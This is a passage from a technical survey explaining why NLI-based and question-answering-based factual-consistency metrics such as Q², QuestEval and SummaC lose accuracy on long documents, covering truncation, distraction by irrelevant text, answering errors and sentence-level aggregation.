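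The sharp drop may have a second cause besides truncation. DocNLI's short claims come mostly from SQuAD, whose paragraphs typically have 27 to 237 words, or up to about 310 subword tokens. DocNLI's news summaries typically have at least 40 words, so they are too long to meet the 20-token limit for short claims. Short claims with premises beyond 400 tokens must therefore be unusual cases, probably from news. The curve may show a change from Wikipedia text, which the model had trained on in FEVER and VitaminC, to news at about the point where truncation begins.

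Truncation lowers accuracy on DocNLI, but it matters less than the other differences between RoBERTa-large and Longformer-base. Longformer-base, an encoder for long documents, generally did better when Yin and colleagues let it read more text. But it reached an F1 of only 0.44 when reading up to 1,300 tokens, while RoBERTa-large, which cuts everything after 512 tokens, reached about 0.61. RoBERTa-large has more than twice as many parameters, and Yin and colleagues suspect that they lacked the computing power to find good settings for Longformer.

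Truncation also hurts accuracy less on DocNLI than on contracts. Most DocNLI premises have fewer than 150 words, because the dataset reuses summaries as premises. News articles also usually put the main facts first, whereas the relevant clause in a contract can be anywhere.

Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, studied truncation in Laya, an encoder that answers multiple-choice questions about a text, such as whether a message is urgent. Laya's task isn't entailment, but it reads its input in one pass, as an NLI model does. Its default limit is 512 tokens. To isolate the effect of truncation, Khan and T placed a short text that determined the answer at different points in an 1,800-token document of irrelevant sentences. When that text lay entirely beyond the limit, Laya answered 26.4% of questions correctly, about the same as the 27.0% expected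 from guessing.

Laya's confidence averaged 0.57 whether or not its input included the evidence. Users of a consistency metric probably can't rely on low confidence to detect truncation either, and would do better to compare each document's length with the input limit.

### Distraction by irrelevant text

A model may also fail when all the evidence fits within its length limit. Bruno and Roth suspected that less relevant paragraphs cause such errors, so for each claim they kept only the five paragraphs that best matched it according to BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words. The table gives the accuracy of five models trained only on short premises.

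| Model (input limit) | Short premise | Long premise, first 512 tokens | Long premise, as much as fits | Long premise, five best paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-xxlarge (512) | 0.883 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.816 |
| RoBERTa-large (512) | 0.887 | 0.718 | 0.718 | 0.777 |
| BART-large (1,024) | 0.890 | 0.699 | 0.667 | 0.813 |
| BigBird-base (4,096) | 0.842 | 0.657 | 0.648 | 0.767 |
| Longformer-base (4,096) | 0.779 | 0.604 | 0.541 | 0.691 |

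All five entailment models lost 14 to 24 points of accuracy from short premises to long ones, and the filter recovered between a third and two thirds of that loss. Label errors can explain only a little of it, because the automatic labels matched the labels that human annotators agreed on for 92.0% of short-premise examples and 88.8% of long-premise ones.

The recovery has different causes in different models. ALBERT and RoBERTa received only the first 512 tokens of each opinion. Bruno and Roth had copied the closing paragraphs to the front to stop models from relying on cues near the start, so the input to these two models was little more than the end of the case. The filter gave them text that truncation had removed, which must account for much of their gain.

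Longformer and BigBird are more informative because they can process the whole opinion. Both did worse with all of it than with only the first 512 tokens. Longformer lost 6 points in the table and BigBird only about 1, but versions of the two models with extra NLI training lost 5 to 9 points. The models had been trained only on short premises, so the unfamiliar length could be the reason.

A lack of training on long premises doesn't fully explain the loss, because models trained on them still lose accuracy. The three versions of BigBird scored 0.757 to 0.770 after training on whole opinions, and 0.819 to 0.829 after training on the five selected paragraphs instead. The irrelevant paragraphs lowered scores by about six points even though the model had been trained on full opinions and could process their entire length. Distraction is the natural explanation, but BigBird and Longformer also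 save computation by letting each token exchange information with only some of the others, so they may have failed to connect the claim with a distant paragraph.

One of the legal examples contains a distracting passage. The claim is that a city did nothing to create or increase the danger on a residential street. The court agreed, reasoning that managing traffic is too indirect to count as creating or increasing danger. But the court also wrote in the same opinion that the city knew about the risk of accidents and intentionally left the speed limit unchanged. Read alone, that passage seems to count against the claim.

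Bruno and Roth emphasise a five-point gap that remains after filtering. The best model trained on long premises scored 0.875, while the best model without such training scored 0.825. Both read five paragraphs per case at test time, so the length of the test input can't be the cause. The better model was trained on paragraphs selected from whole opinions, and the other on selections from the cited pages. The gap shows that it helps to train a model on the kind of input it will later receive.

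Other document-level results are consistent with distraction but don't isolate it. *R²F* (2022) reports F1 scores more than 10 points lower on longer samples, both for a model that reads the whole document and for one that first retrieves relevant sentences. Retrieval helped most on the longer samples, where it would reduce both truncation and distraction.

The oldest controlled test, from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), adds "and true is true" five times to the end of each MNLI premise, which leaves the correct label unchanged. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) applied the same test to newer models and gives the example "Then he ran", padded this way and paired with the hypothesis "He ran like an athlete". A recent NLI encoder, tasksource's *ModernBERT-base-nli*, scores 0.87 on both this test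 and ordinary MNLI, but it was trained on both datasets, and the padding is only 20 words long. A model can evidently learn to ignore a little meaningless repetition, but this result doesn't show how well it would handle several paragraphs of real prose.

Khan and T found a much larger effect when the evidence was within Laya's input limit. The released model answered 60% of questions correctly when the evidence came first in the document. When 100 tokens of office notices came before it, accuracy fell to 38%, even with the input limit raised to 2,048 tokens. The whole document was 1,800 tokens long in both cases, so only the position of the irrelevant text changed. Laya seems to have learned to rely on the evidence being at the start.

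### How attention could cause distraction

A Transformer combines information from different tokens through *attention*. For each token, the model computes a relevance score for every token it can attend to. Softmax then turns these scores into weights, just as it turns an NLI model's label scores into probabilities.

Suppose that ten tokens of evidence each have a score of 3 and all the others have a score of 0 (invented numbers). The share of attention that goes to the evidence is then 10e³ / (10e³ + *n* − 10), which shrinks as the number of tokens *n* grows:

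| Tokens in the input | Attention on the evidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 91% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 200 | 51% |
| 500 | 29% |
| 2,000 | 9% |

A model can compensate by giving the evidence a higher score. At 500 tokens, a score of about 6.2 would bring the evidence's share of attention back to 91%. But in a 30-token premise, a score of 3 already gives the evidence nearly all the attention, so training on premises of that length does little to push the score higher. If real models work like this, training on short texts would make them more likely to attend to irrelevant text in long premises.

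Irrelevant text can also draw attention away from the evidence by scoring as high. If ten tokens in another passage also score 3, they receive as much attention as the evidence, however long the document is. The court's remark about the speed limit could score this high because it concerns the same city, street and danger as the claim.

This explanation is conjecture for NLI encoders. Real models have many layers, each with several sets of attention weights called *heads*, and some heads may ignore irrelevant text completely. Dilution also can't explain the position effect in Laya, since the amount of filler stayed constant. The experiments do show that extra text and the position of the evidence can lower accuracy.

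*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) provides more direct evidence of a mechanism, in language models that answer factual questions. It placed irrelevant text before the question and identified heads that attend to this text and lower the model's score for the correct answer. The effect appeared with sentences about physics, another country's geography, and a different fact about the country in the question. However, those models were recalling facts from their training, whereas an NLI encoder has to find its evidence in the document.

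### Longer claims

Accuracy also falls as the hypothesis gets longer. On DocNLI, F1 declined with hypothesis length both for the models that Yin and colleagues trained on the dataset and for the model of Schuster and colleagues, which was not trained on it. Schuster and colleagues conjecture that longer hypotheses are more ambiguous because they are more likely to contain several claims, each open to question.

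Suppose a model correctly accepts 95% of supported claims, makes its errors independently, and rejects an output if it classifies any claim as unsupported. It will accept a consistent output 95% of the time if the output has one claim, but only 60% of the time if it has ten (0.95¹⁰). A model that scores the whole output at once is likely to make the opposite mistake and accept an output with one unsupported claim among many supported ones. Laban and colleagues give an example in which an NLI model accepts a summary containing a claim that no sentence in the article supports.

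Yin and colleagues made their false summaries by changing a fixed number of words or names, or one sentence, however long the summary was. The altered part is therefore a smaller share of a long summary, which adds to the difficulty.

Claim length and document length are hard to separate in these data. DocNLI's single-sentence claims are mostly paired with short Wikipedia paragraphs, while its long claims are summaries of news articles. The experiments of Mishra and colleagues have the same problem. Their MNLI model picked the correct sentence 81.8% of the time when it compared one sentence with another. When it ranked whole summaries against whole articles, it put a correct summary first only 49.5% of the time, but both texts were longer. It is therefore a strength of the analysis by Schuster and colleagues that they restricted it to short claims.

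### Encoders with longer input limits

Newer encoders have made truncation less of a problem. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, which takes up to 8,192 tokens, while most earlier encoders took 512. That is enough for nearly all the agreements in ContractNLI, but some documents are still too long. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) reports that cutting a 15,000-token document to 8,000 tokens removes about half the supporting evidence.

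The tasksource model, which is built on ModernBERT, scores 0.87 on segments of the ContractNLI agreements and 0.79 on the full agreements. This suggests that long premises are harder even for a model with a high input limit. However, the two test sets may contain different mixes of claims, and the model card does not give the input length used for the full agreements, so truncation could explain part of the difference.

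Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, tested two earlier long-document encoders, Longformer and the Hierarchical Attention Transformer, on summaries of book chapters. The chapters average 5,101 tokens and the summaries 505. In about half of the summaries, GPT-4o had either inserted an invented sentence or rewritten one to contradict the original. After training on 5,653 such examples, neither model could tell the altered summaries from the faithful ones. Balanced accuracy, calculated from the published precision and recall, was about 50% for each.

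Several causes probably contribute. The average chapter exceeds Longformer's limit of 4,096 tokens, and a single wrong sentence is easy to miss in a summary of 505. The task was also hard for GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, which reached a balanced accuracy of only 57.4%. But the result shows that neither a limit of several thousand tokens nor training on long documents is enough to solve the problem.

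Models with the same input limit can also score very differently. *Polish ModernBERT* (Perełkiewicz, Dadas and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Polish benchmark of five long-document tasks, one of which checks whether claims are consistent with book plot summaries. The paper's smaller ModernBERT averaged 77.2 across the five tasks, while an older encoder design with the same 8,192-token limit averaged 67.5. The gap between the larger versions was under three points.

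ModernBERT's own design may reduce its accuracy on long premises. To save computation, only every third layer lets each token attend to the whole input, and the other layers restrict it to a window of 128 tokens. A claim can therefore draw directly on distant evidence in only a third of the layers. *Avey-B* (2026) hypothesizes that this is why ModernBERT did worse than NeoBERT, an encoder with full attention in every layer, at finding facts hidden in long texts. But in one of the tests, the larger ModernBERT's score fell only from 68.8 to 67.2 as the input grew to about 4,000 tokens, so length was not the main cause of its weakness there.

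Khan and T measured how a higher token limit and training on long documents work together. Raising Laya's limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens improved the released model's score by 6.2 points, averaged over all positions of the evidence. Khan and T also trained a version on short texts plus 761 copies of them embedded in 100 to 900 words of office notices. The higher limit improved this version's score by 21.6 points. When the evidence was within the limit, this version scored 27.6 points higher than one trained on the short texts alone.

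But the benefit depended on the surrounding text. The 27.6-point gain came from tests that again used office notices as filler, but with different sentences. The gain shrank to 13.2 points when the filler was encyclopedia sentences, which the model had not seen in training. It disappeared (−2.0 points) when the filler came from the other question types, such as a customer complaint placed around a hardware report. Khan and T used synthetic documents and a single model, so the exact figures may not carry over to NLI. Still, the model had apparently learned to skip one kind of irrelevant text, but not to find the relevant passage among similar ones. In a contract or a company report, most of the text around the evidence is of the same kind as the evidence.

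## Why question-answering metrics lose accuracy on long documents

A question-answering metric has to find each answer in the grounding document. Its other steps work on the output or on short answers, so a long document causes trouble mainly in the answering step. Q², one of the three metrics in *TRUE*'s length analysis, is an example of this.

### The Q² procedure on one example

Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, designed the metric for dialogue replies based on Wikipedia, but it also works on summaries. Take the news item about Phyllis Schlafly, who died at her home in Missouri, aged 92. An invented summary reads: "Phyllis Schlafly has died at home in Missouri at the age of 87." Q² scores it in six steps:

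1. *Choose answers.* Q² marks the names and noun phrases in the output.
2. *Generate questions.* For each marked phrase, a model reads the output and writes five questions that the phrase should answer.
3. *Filter.* A second model answers the questions from the output. Q² discards any question whose answer differs from the marked phrase, along with questions about "I" or "you", which tend to concern opinions. It keeps the top-ranked question that remains for each phrase.
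4. *Answer.* The second model answers the same questions from the grounding document. It either copies a phrase from the document or returns "no answer".
5. *Compare.* Identical answers score 1 and "no answer" scores 0. In all other cases, an NLI model takes the question plus the document's answer as its premise, and the question plus the output's answer as its hypothesis. Entailment scores 1 and contradiction 0. If the verdict is neutral, the score is the word overlap between the answers. For example, "Friday" and "Friday afternoon" share one word out of one and two, which gives 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67.
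6. *Average.* The mean over all questions is the consistency score.

With invented questions, the result might look like this:

| Question | Answer from the output | Answer from the document | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has died in Missouri? | Phyllis Schlafly | Phyllis Schlafly | identical | 1 |
| Where in Missouri did Schlafly die? | home | her home | entailment | 1 |
| In which state did Schlafly die? | Missouri | Missouri | identical | 1 |
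| How old was Schlafly? | 87 | 92 | contradiction | 0 |

The average is 0.75. A summary with the correct age would score 1.00.

The first three steps use only the output, so the questions stay the same however long the document is. The comparison uses only the question and two short answers. Apart from the answering step, the document's length directly affects Q² only when no question survives the filter. Q² then falls back on an NLI model that takes the whole document as input, with all the problems that long premises cause. This happened for 6–8% of the replies that Honovich and colleagues labelled, and for about 20% of a random sample, which contained more small talk.

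### Errors in the answering step

Now suppose the grounding document is a full obituary and the summary gives the correct age. The obituary also names the state where Schlafly grew up, and the answering model picks that state instead of Missouri. The third question then scores 0, and the correct summary drops from 1.00 to 0.75. The false summary got the same score with the short news item, so ROC AUC would count the two as a tie. If the sentence about the death lay beyond the input limit, all four questions could fail. An error can also raise a score. If the obituary mentions a colleague aged 87 and the model picks that age, the false summary gets a perfect score.

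*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a later metric of the same kind, gives an example. An article about the band Twisted Sister reports that "the band will also perform two shows" in honour of someone named Pero. The summary reads "The band will perform two shows", which the article supports. But the answering model classified the question "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable, so the question scored 0. When forced to answer, the model gave "Twisted Sister", which would have scored 0.80. If a second question about the number of shows scored 1, this error would lower the summary's average from 0.90 to 0.50.

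Forcing the question-answering model to answer every question can make the metric less accurate. When Fabbri and colleagues removed the zero score for unanswerable questions, balanced accuracy fell from 77.5% to 72.1%. A false detail in a summary often appears elsewhere in the article in a different context, and a model that must answer may return that detail.

Some questions also have several correct answers in the document. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) gives the example "Where was there heavy rain?" The question seems clear to a model that reads only the summary, which mentions only Cambridgeshire. But the article also reports heavy rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire, so the answering model may reasonably name those. Longer documents probably contain more such answers. More specific questions help.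 Fabbri and colleagues got 77.5% with a model that wrote questions of about 17 tokens, and 74.3% with the same type of model trained to write questions of about 10 tokens.

### How much these errors matter

Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions about BBC summaries by hand. The question-answering model got 1.75% of them wrong when given the one-sentence summary and 32.5% wrong when given the article. Length is only one possible reason for the difference. The questions use wording from the summary, which makes them easier to answer from the summary, and the model was trained on Wikipedia paragraphs instead of news. Wang and colleagues blame the model's poor transfer to the new material.

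Question-answering models probably mislabel some questions as unanswerable even when the document is short. Honovich and colleagues found that the model labeled 10% to 15% of the questions about consistent replies as unanswerable, although the sources were very short. Some of those labels may be correct, since a reply can include small talk that the source doesn't cover.

If answering errors were the main weakness on news articles, a better answering model should help considerably. In two experiments, it did not:

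- Fabbri and colleagues compared five answering models, and balanced accuracy ranged only from 75.7% to 77.5%. They concluded that answering ability was not the bottleneck. However, they used the same model throughout to decide which questions were answerable, so the comparison doesn't cover wrong "no answer" verdicts.
- Wang and colleagues did let those verdicts vary. Their three models scored between 76 and 84 on a standard test of Wikipedia questions. The best of them gave the lowest correlation with human judgements on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, 0.51 compared with 0.55 for the weakest.

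A higher score on Wikipedia paragraphs may not mean fewer errors on news articles. Still, these results make it less likely that answering errors explain most of the accuracy Q² loses on documents slightly longer than 200 tokens.

### How averaging hides a false detail

The false Schlafly summary got the age wrong but still scored 0.75 on four questions, and it would have scored 0.90 on ten. A single error lowers the score less when the output yields more questions, and this would be true even if the source document were one sentence long. The dialogue replies that Honovich and colleagues labelled yielded about 2.3 questions each, while Fabbri and colleagues extracted more than ten noun phrases from the average news summary. The problem is therefore worse for news summaries, which also have the longest source documents.

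Question-answering metrics generate no question about some false details. Kamoi and colleagues found that 24% to 29% of the wrong words in three sets of summaries were outside names and noun phrases. The French police summary in *TRUE* has an error of this kind, the adverb in "worked illegally", and Q² gave the summary a high score.

Averaging also makes the metric more sensitive to answering errors. Suppose that each output has *m* questions, that an inconsistent output has exactly one false detail, and that the question about it always scores 0. For every true detail, the answering model fails with probability *e*, independently of the others, and the question then scores 0. The expected scores are:

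- consistent output: 1 − *e*
- inconsistent output: (1 − *e*)(*m* − 1)/*m*

The gap between them is (1 − *e*)/*m*, so with many questions a few random errors can easily reverse the order. Under these assumptions, ROC AUC works out as follows:

| Answering errors | 1 question | 4 questions | 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
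| 20% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

If a longer document raised the error rate from 5% to 10%, the AUC would fall by about 0.03 for outputs with one question and by 0.08 for outputs with ten. Real inconsistent summaries often contain several errors, which makes them easier to detect than those in this model.

*TRUE* suggests using the lowest question score instead of the average, although this rejects more consistent outputs. For example, with ten questions and a 10% error rate per question, only 35% of consistent outputs would avoid a zero (0.9¹⁰), and the AUC would be 0.67, lower than with averaging.

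Long questions happen to reduce this problem because they can repeat errors from the summary. For example, the answer to "Who died in Missouri at the age of 87?" is a name that the summary gets right, but the question includes the wrong age. A careful answering model returns "no answer", so the false age makes the summary fail two questions instead of one. In one set of inconsistent BBC summaries, Kamoi and colleagues found that 93% of the questions from Fabbri and colleagues' metric repeated unsupported material. In such cases, the metric marks the wrong detail as an error, but it gives the summary a suitably lower score.

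### QuestEval and the cost of asking questions

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, combined two kinds of questions. The precision half resembles Q², with questions from the summary and answers from the document, but it compares answers by word overlap alone. The recall half works in the opposite direction. It generates questions from the document and checks whether the summary can answer them:

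recall = Σ *w*(*q*) × (1 − *p*(no answer to *q* in the summary)) / Σ *w*(*q*)

Here *w*(*q*) is a learned estimate of how important question *q* is. The final score is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall.

Document length affects QuestEval through recall, which Q² doesn't measure. A short summary of a long report may be fully supported and still answer few questions about the report. With a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 gives a score of 0.67, and a recall of 0.1 gives 0.18. QuestEval's weights are meant to reduce this effect by favouring the details that people include in summaries, but recall still measures coverage rather than factual consistency. Precision alone correlated better with human ratings of consistency than the full metric did, at 0.47 against 0.42 on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.33 against 0.29 on BBC summaries.

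Asking questions about the document is also slow. In 2021, Laban and colleagues timed several metrics on 503 news articles, averaging 33 sentences, with a single graphics processor:

| Metric | Documents per minute | Time for all 503 |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 22.7 | 22 minutes |
| SummaC-ZS (sentence by sentence) | 435 | 70 seconds |
| NLI model reading the whole document | 6,200 | 5 seconds |

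QuestEval's running time grows with the number of names and other entities in the document and with the number of candidate wordings that the question generator explores. Scialom and colleagues found that exploring one candidate instead of twenty lowered the average correlation with human ratings only from 0.356 to 0.344, so much of the time spent on candidates can be saved. Q² generates questions only from the output, but its answering model has to process the document again for each question.

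### Answering questions from long documents in 2026

*TRUE* cites three benchmarks of long-text comprehension, NarrativeQA (2018), QuALITY (2021) and SCROLLS (2022), as evidence that long inputs might be hard for question-answering models. All three are too old to be good guides to current systems.

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) of Kamiwaza AI tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on inputs of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Roig filled a database with invented facts and used templates to generate documents from it, so the correct answer to every question was known in advance. Some questions could be answered from a single document, and others required combining several. A third group asked about people or details missing from the documents, and any specific answer counted as a fabrication. The table gives the fabrication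 rates of four models at their best settings.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |

Roig tested only 11 models at 200,000 tokens, and none stayed below 10%. Only two of them were among the seven that had stayed below 10% at 32,000, so the best possible rate at 200,000 could be lower than those measured. Comparing each model with itself at different lengths is safer. Of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 25 were less accurate overall at 128,000, and the median loss was 10.4 percentage points. That figure includes questions that combine several documents, which are harder than the questions Q² usually asks. On single-document questions, Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 92.9% correct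 at 32,000 tokens to 81.7% at 200,000.

Roig measured how well models answer questions, not how well a metric separates consistent outputs from inconsistent ones. In Q², a missed answer would lower the score of a supported output. A fabricated answer would often leave the score correct, because the question concerns an unsupported detail and should score 0 anyway. If a summary invents an age of 87 and the answering model invents 90, the answers still conflict. A fabricated answer wrongly raises the score only when it agrees with the output.

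The shortest inputs in Roig's study are more than a hundred times as long as the threshold in *TRUE*, so the results don't show how well these models would answer questions about a 500-word article. Newer models, including the closed ones that Roig did not test, may do better at every length.

The QAGS, Q², QuestEval and QAFactEval papers group their main results by dataset rather than document length, so the Q² curve in *TRUE* is more direct evidence of the effect of length. Q² would suit a padding experiment like those of Levy and colleagues. Any change in its score there would have to come from the answering step, unless Q² used its NLI fallback.

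## Scoring sentence by sentence and combining the scores

NLI models do best on short premises, so a sentence-level metric splits a long document into sentences, runs an NLI model with each sentence as the premise, and combines the results. In the four document collections that Schuster and colleagues measured, sentences average 30 to 33 subword tokens, which is close to the average premise length in NLI training data and far below the usual input limit of 512.

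Laban and colleagues adopted this approach after pilot experiments in which NLI models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. Their method has two versions, SummaC-ZS and SummaC-Conv, which combine the same table of scores in different ways.

### SummaC-ZS

"ZS" stands for "zero-shot", because this version needs no training beyond that of the NLI model. It has four steps:

1. Split the document into *M* sentences and the summary into *N* sentences. Each summary sentence counts as one claim.
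2. Run the NLI model on every pair, with the document sentence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The entailment probabilities *E* form a matrix with *M* rows and *N* columns.
3. Take the highest value in each column, which is the score of the document sentence that best supports the claim.
4. Average these values over the claims.

As a formula:

score = (1/*N*) × Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*ᵢⱼ

Laban and colleagues illustrate this with a document of four sentences and a summary of three:

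| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest score** | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The summary's score is (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. No document sentence supports the third claim, and without it the score would be 0.985. When the same kind of NLI model is given the whole document and summary at once, its entailment probability is 0.91, which does not reflect the error. The sentence-level score is lower, but a developer with a threshold of 0.5 would still accept the summary. The error is much easier to see in the third claim's score of 0.04 than in the average.

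Step 3 takes the maximum because most of a document is irrelevant to any one claim. In the example, nine of the twelve scores are 0.04 or less. Averaging the first column would give claim 1 a score of 0.36, even though one sentence clearly supports it. In a longer document, the average would be even lower. When Laban and colleagues replaced the maximum with an average, balanced accuracy fell from 72.1% to 62.8%.

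The method runs the NLI model *M* × *N* times, once for each pair of document and summary sentences. An article of 33 sentences and a summary of three require 99 runs. The number of runs grows in proportion to the length of the document, but a computer can process many pairs in parallel.

### SummaC-Conv

A maximum depends on a single score, so one bad prediction can decide the verdict on a claim. SummaC-Conv uses every score in the column instead. It first counts how many scores fall into each of several equal ranges. With five ranges, the columns in the example become:

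| Entailment score | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A small convolutional layer then converts each column of counts into one number. The layer is as wide as the histogram, so this amounts to a weighted sum, with the same learned weights for every claim. The summary's score is again the average over its claims. The real system uses 50 ranges. Laban and colleagues learned the weights from 10,000 artificial examples, in which simple rule-based edits, such as negating a sentence, made some summaries inconsistent.

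SummaC-Conv reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets of news summaries, compared with 72.1% for SummaC-ZS. But its design may cause problems when documents differ greatly in length. The histogram holds counts, not proportions, so 200 irrelevant sentences add about 200 to the lowest ranges. These sentences change the claim's score unless the weights for those ranges are zero.

SummaC-Conv did worse than the simpler SummaC-ZS on longer documents. In *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) tested both on summaries of scientific papers and government reports. For the scientific papers, which average about 4,400 words, SummaC-ZS had a ROC AUC of 0.694 and SummaC-Conv 0.612. For the government reports, which are about 2,000 words long, the scores were 0.794 and 0.653. Something other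 than length could also explain the gap, because SummaC-Conv trailed slightly on news articles too. Zhang and colleagues attribute its weaker results to training on one particular dataset.

### How much splitting helps

To find out which texts to split into sentences, Laban and colleagues tested SummaC-ZS on whole texts and on sentences, using two NLI models, RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI and ALBERT-xlarge trained on both MNLI and VitaminC. The table gives balanced accuracy.

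| Document | Summary | MNLI | MNLI + VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Whole | Sentences | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Sentences | Whole | 58.7% | 68.4% |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Splitting both texts into sentences raised the MNLI model's score by 14 points, but splitting only one raised it by just one or two, probably because a single document sentence can rarely support an entire summary. The model trained on VitaminC gained nothing from splitting both texts and did best when only the summary was split. Laban and colleagues recommend splitting both, but the benefit depends on the NLI model.

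Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, found the same dependence when they compared several ways of dividing documents and summaries. When the summary was split into sentences, splitting the document as well raised balanced accuracy from 58.8% to 74.3% for a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI, and from 60.6% to 72.7% for one trained on ANLI. It lowered the VitaminC model's accuracy from 76.4% to 75.1%. The three models were within three points of each other with split documents and differed widely only with whole documents.

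The length of the training premises doesn't explain why the VitaminC model handles whole documents better, because ANLI has longer premises than VitaminC and the ANLI model did badly. VitaminC pairs the same claim with similar evidence sentences, one supporting it and one not, so training on it may make a model more sensitive to small details. But the VitaminC model also has a different architecture from the other two, and neither study separates the effect of architecture from that of training data.

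Glover and colleagues cut off even the "whole" documents at 500 tokens to match the original experiments, and the average document in these datasets has 679 subword tokens. Splitting therefore gave the VitaminC model text that the cutoff had removed, but the model still did slightly worse. It must have lost about as much by reading sentences in isolation as it gained from the extra text.

The published 72.1% for SummaC-ZS may also be too high, because Laban and colleagues tuned the metric's thresholds on the test examples. They confirmed this to Glover and colleagues.

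### False matches in long documents

Taking the maximum has a cost that grows with document length. Suppose that an NLI model wrongly finds support for an unsupported claim in a fraction *f* of document sentences, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one false match among *M* sentences is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴹ

The table uses an error rate of 2%. Its last column gives the ROC AUC for single claims, assuming that every supported claim scores one and that an unsupported claim scores one if there is a false match and zero otherwise. The AUC is then one minus half the chance of a false match.

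| Document sentences | Chance of a false match | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.91 |
| 33 | 49% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.57 |

An NLI model that is 98% accurate on unsupported pairs could therefore be little better than guessing on a document of 100 sentences.

Real losses are probably smaller because errors tend to cluster. Some false claims closely resemble the document and produce several false matches, while others produce none. Genuine support may also score 0.99 and still outrank a false match at 0.70. The risk of a false match also depends on what the other sentences are about. A sentence about the weather is unlikely to be mistaken for evidence about a company's profits, but a sentence about another year's profits could be.

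SummaC-ZS scores each pair separately, so adding a sentence to the document leaves every existing score unchanged. The highest score for a claim can therefore rise but not fall, and the only error that irrelevant text can cause is a high score for an unsupported claim. When an NLI model reads the whole document at once, irrelevant text could also lower the score of a supported claim.

The sentence with the highest entailment score can be unrelated to the claim. Schuster and colleagues found an example in a non-disclosure agreement from ContractNLI. The claim was that confidential information includes only technical information, which one clause contradicts by defining confidential information as information "of whatever form relating to the Project". However, the highest-scoring sentence was the fragment "You the subject-matter expert". Such a fragment does no harm if its score is low, but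 the average agreement in the collection has about 80 sentences, and any of them could score too high.

The released SummaC code limits this problem with two rules that Zhang and colleagues found in it. It ignores document sentences of fewer than 10 tokens, which would remove the fragment above, and it truncates the document after the first 100 sentences. Truncation rarely affects news articles, but the scientific papers in Zhang and colleagues' collection average 195 sentences. The metric did better when the researchers removed both rules, so the rules apparently discarded more useful evidence than false matches.

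### Evidence spread over several sentences

Splitting can also make a supported claim look unsupported. Suppose an obituary reads: "Phyllis Schlafly died at home on Monday. She was 92." A summary states that Schlafly died at 92. The first sentence lacks her age, and the second lacks her name and the fact that she died. An NLI model should label the summary neutral when it is paired with either sentence, so the correct summary gets a low score even though the model made no mistake.

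Zhang and colleagues matched summary sentences to document sentences by shared words to estimate how often a summary sentence draws on several document sentences. In news articles, government reports and chemistry papers, 18% to 48% of summary sentences did. In at least half of these cases, the source sentences did not fit within a window of five sentences. They spanned 15 sentences or more in 64% of the cases from government reports and 71% from chemistry papers.

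Shared words are only a rough guide, since one of the matched sentences may be enough to support the claim. But the distances help to explain why Laban and colleagues gained little from using blocks of two neighbouring sentences instead of single sentences. Balanced accuracy rose from 70.3% to 71.2% for the MNLI model and from 72.1% to 72.5% for the VitaminC model. Joining neighbouring sentences can help with a case like "She was 92", but not when the evidence is several paragraphs apart.

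Some claims are hard to match because they contain several facts. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a summary sentence states that Lufthansa has launched a new legal challenge against a strike by its pilots, and that the strike could cancel more than 1,000 flights. The article mentions the challenge in its first sentence and the pilots' strike in its second, but never gives the figure of 1,000. None of its ten sentences gets a high entailment score for the full claim. The low score is correct, but it doesn't show that half the claim is true.

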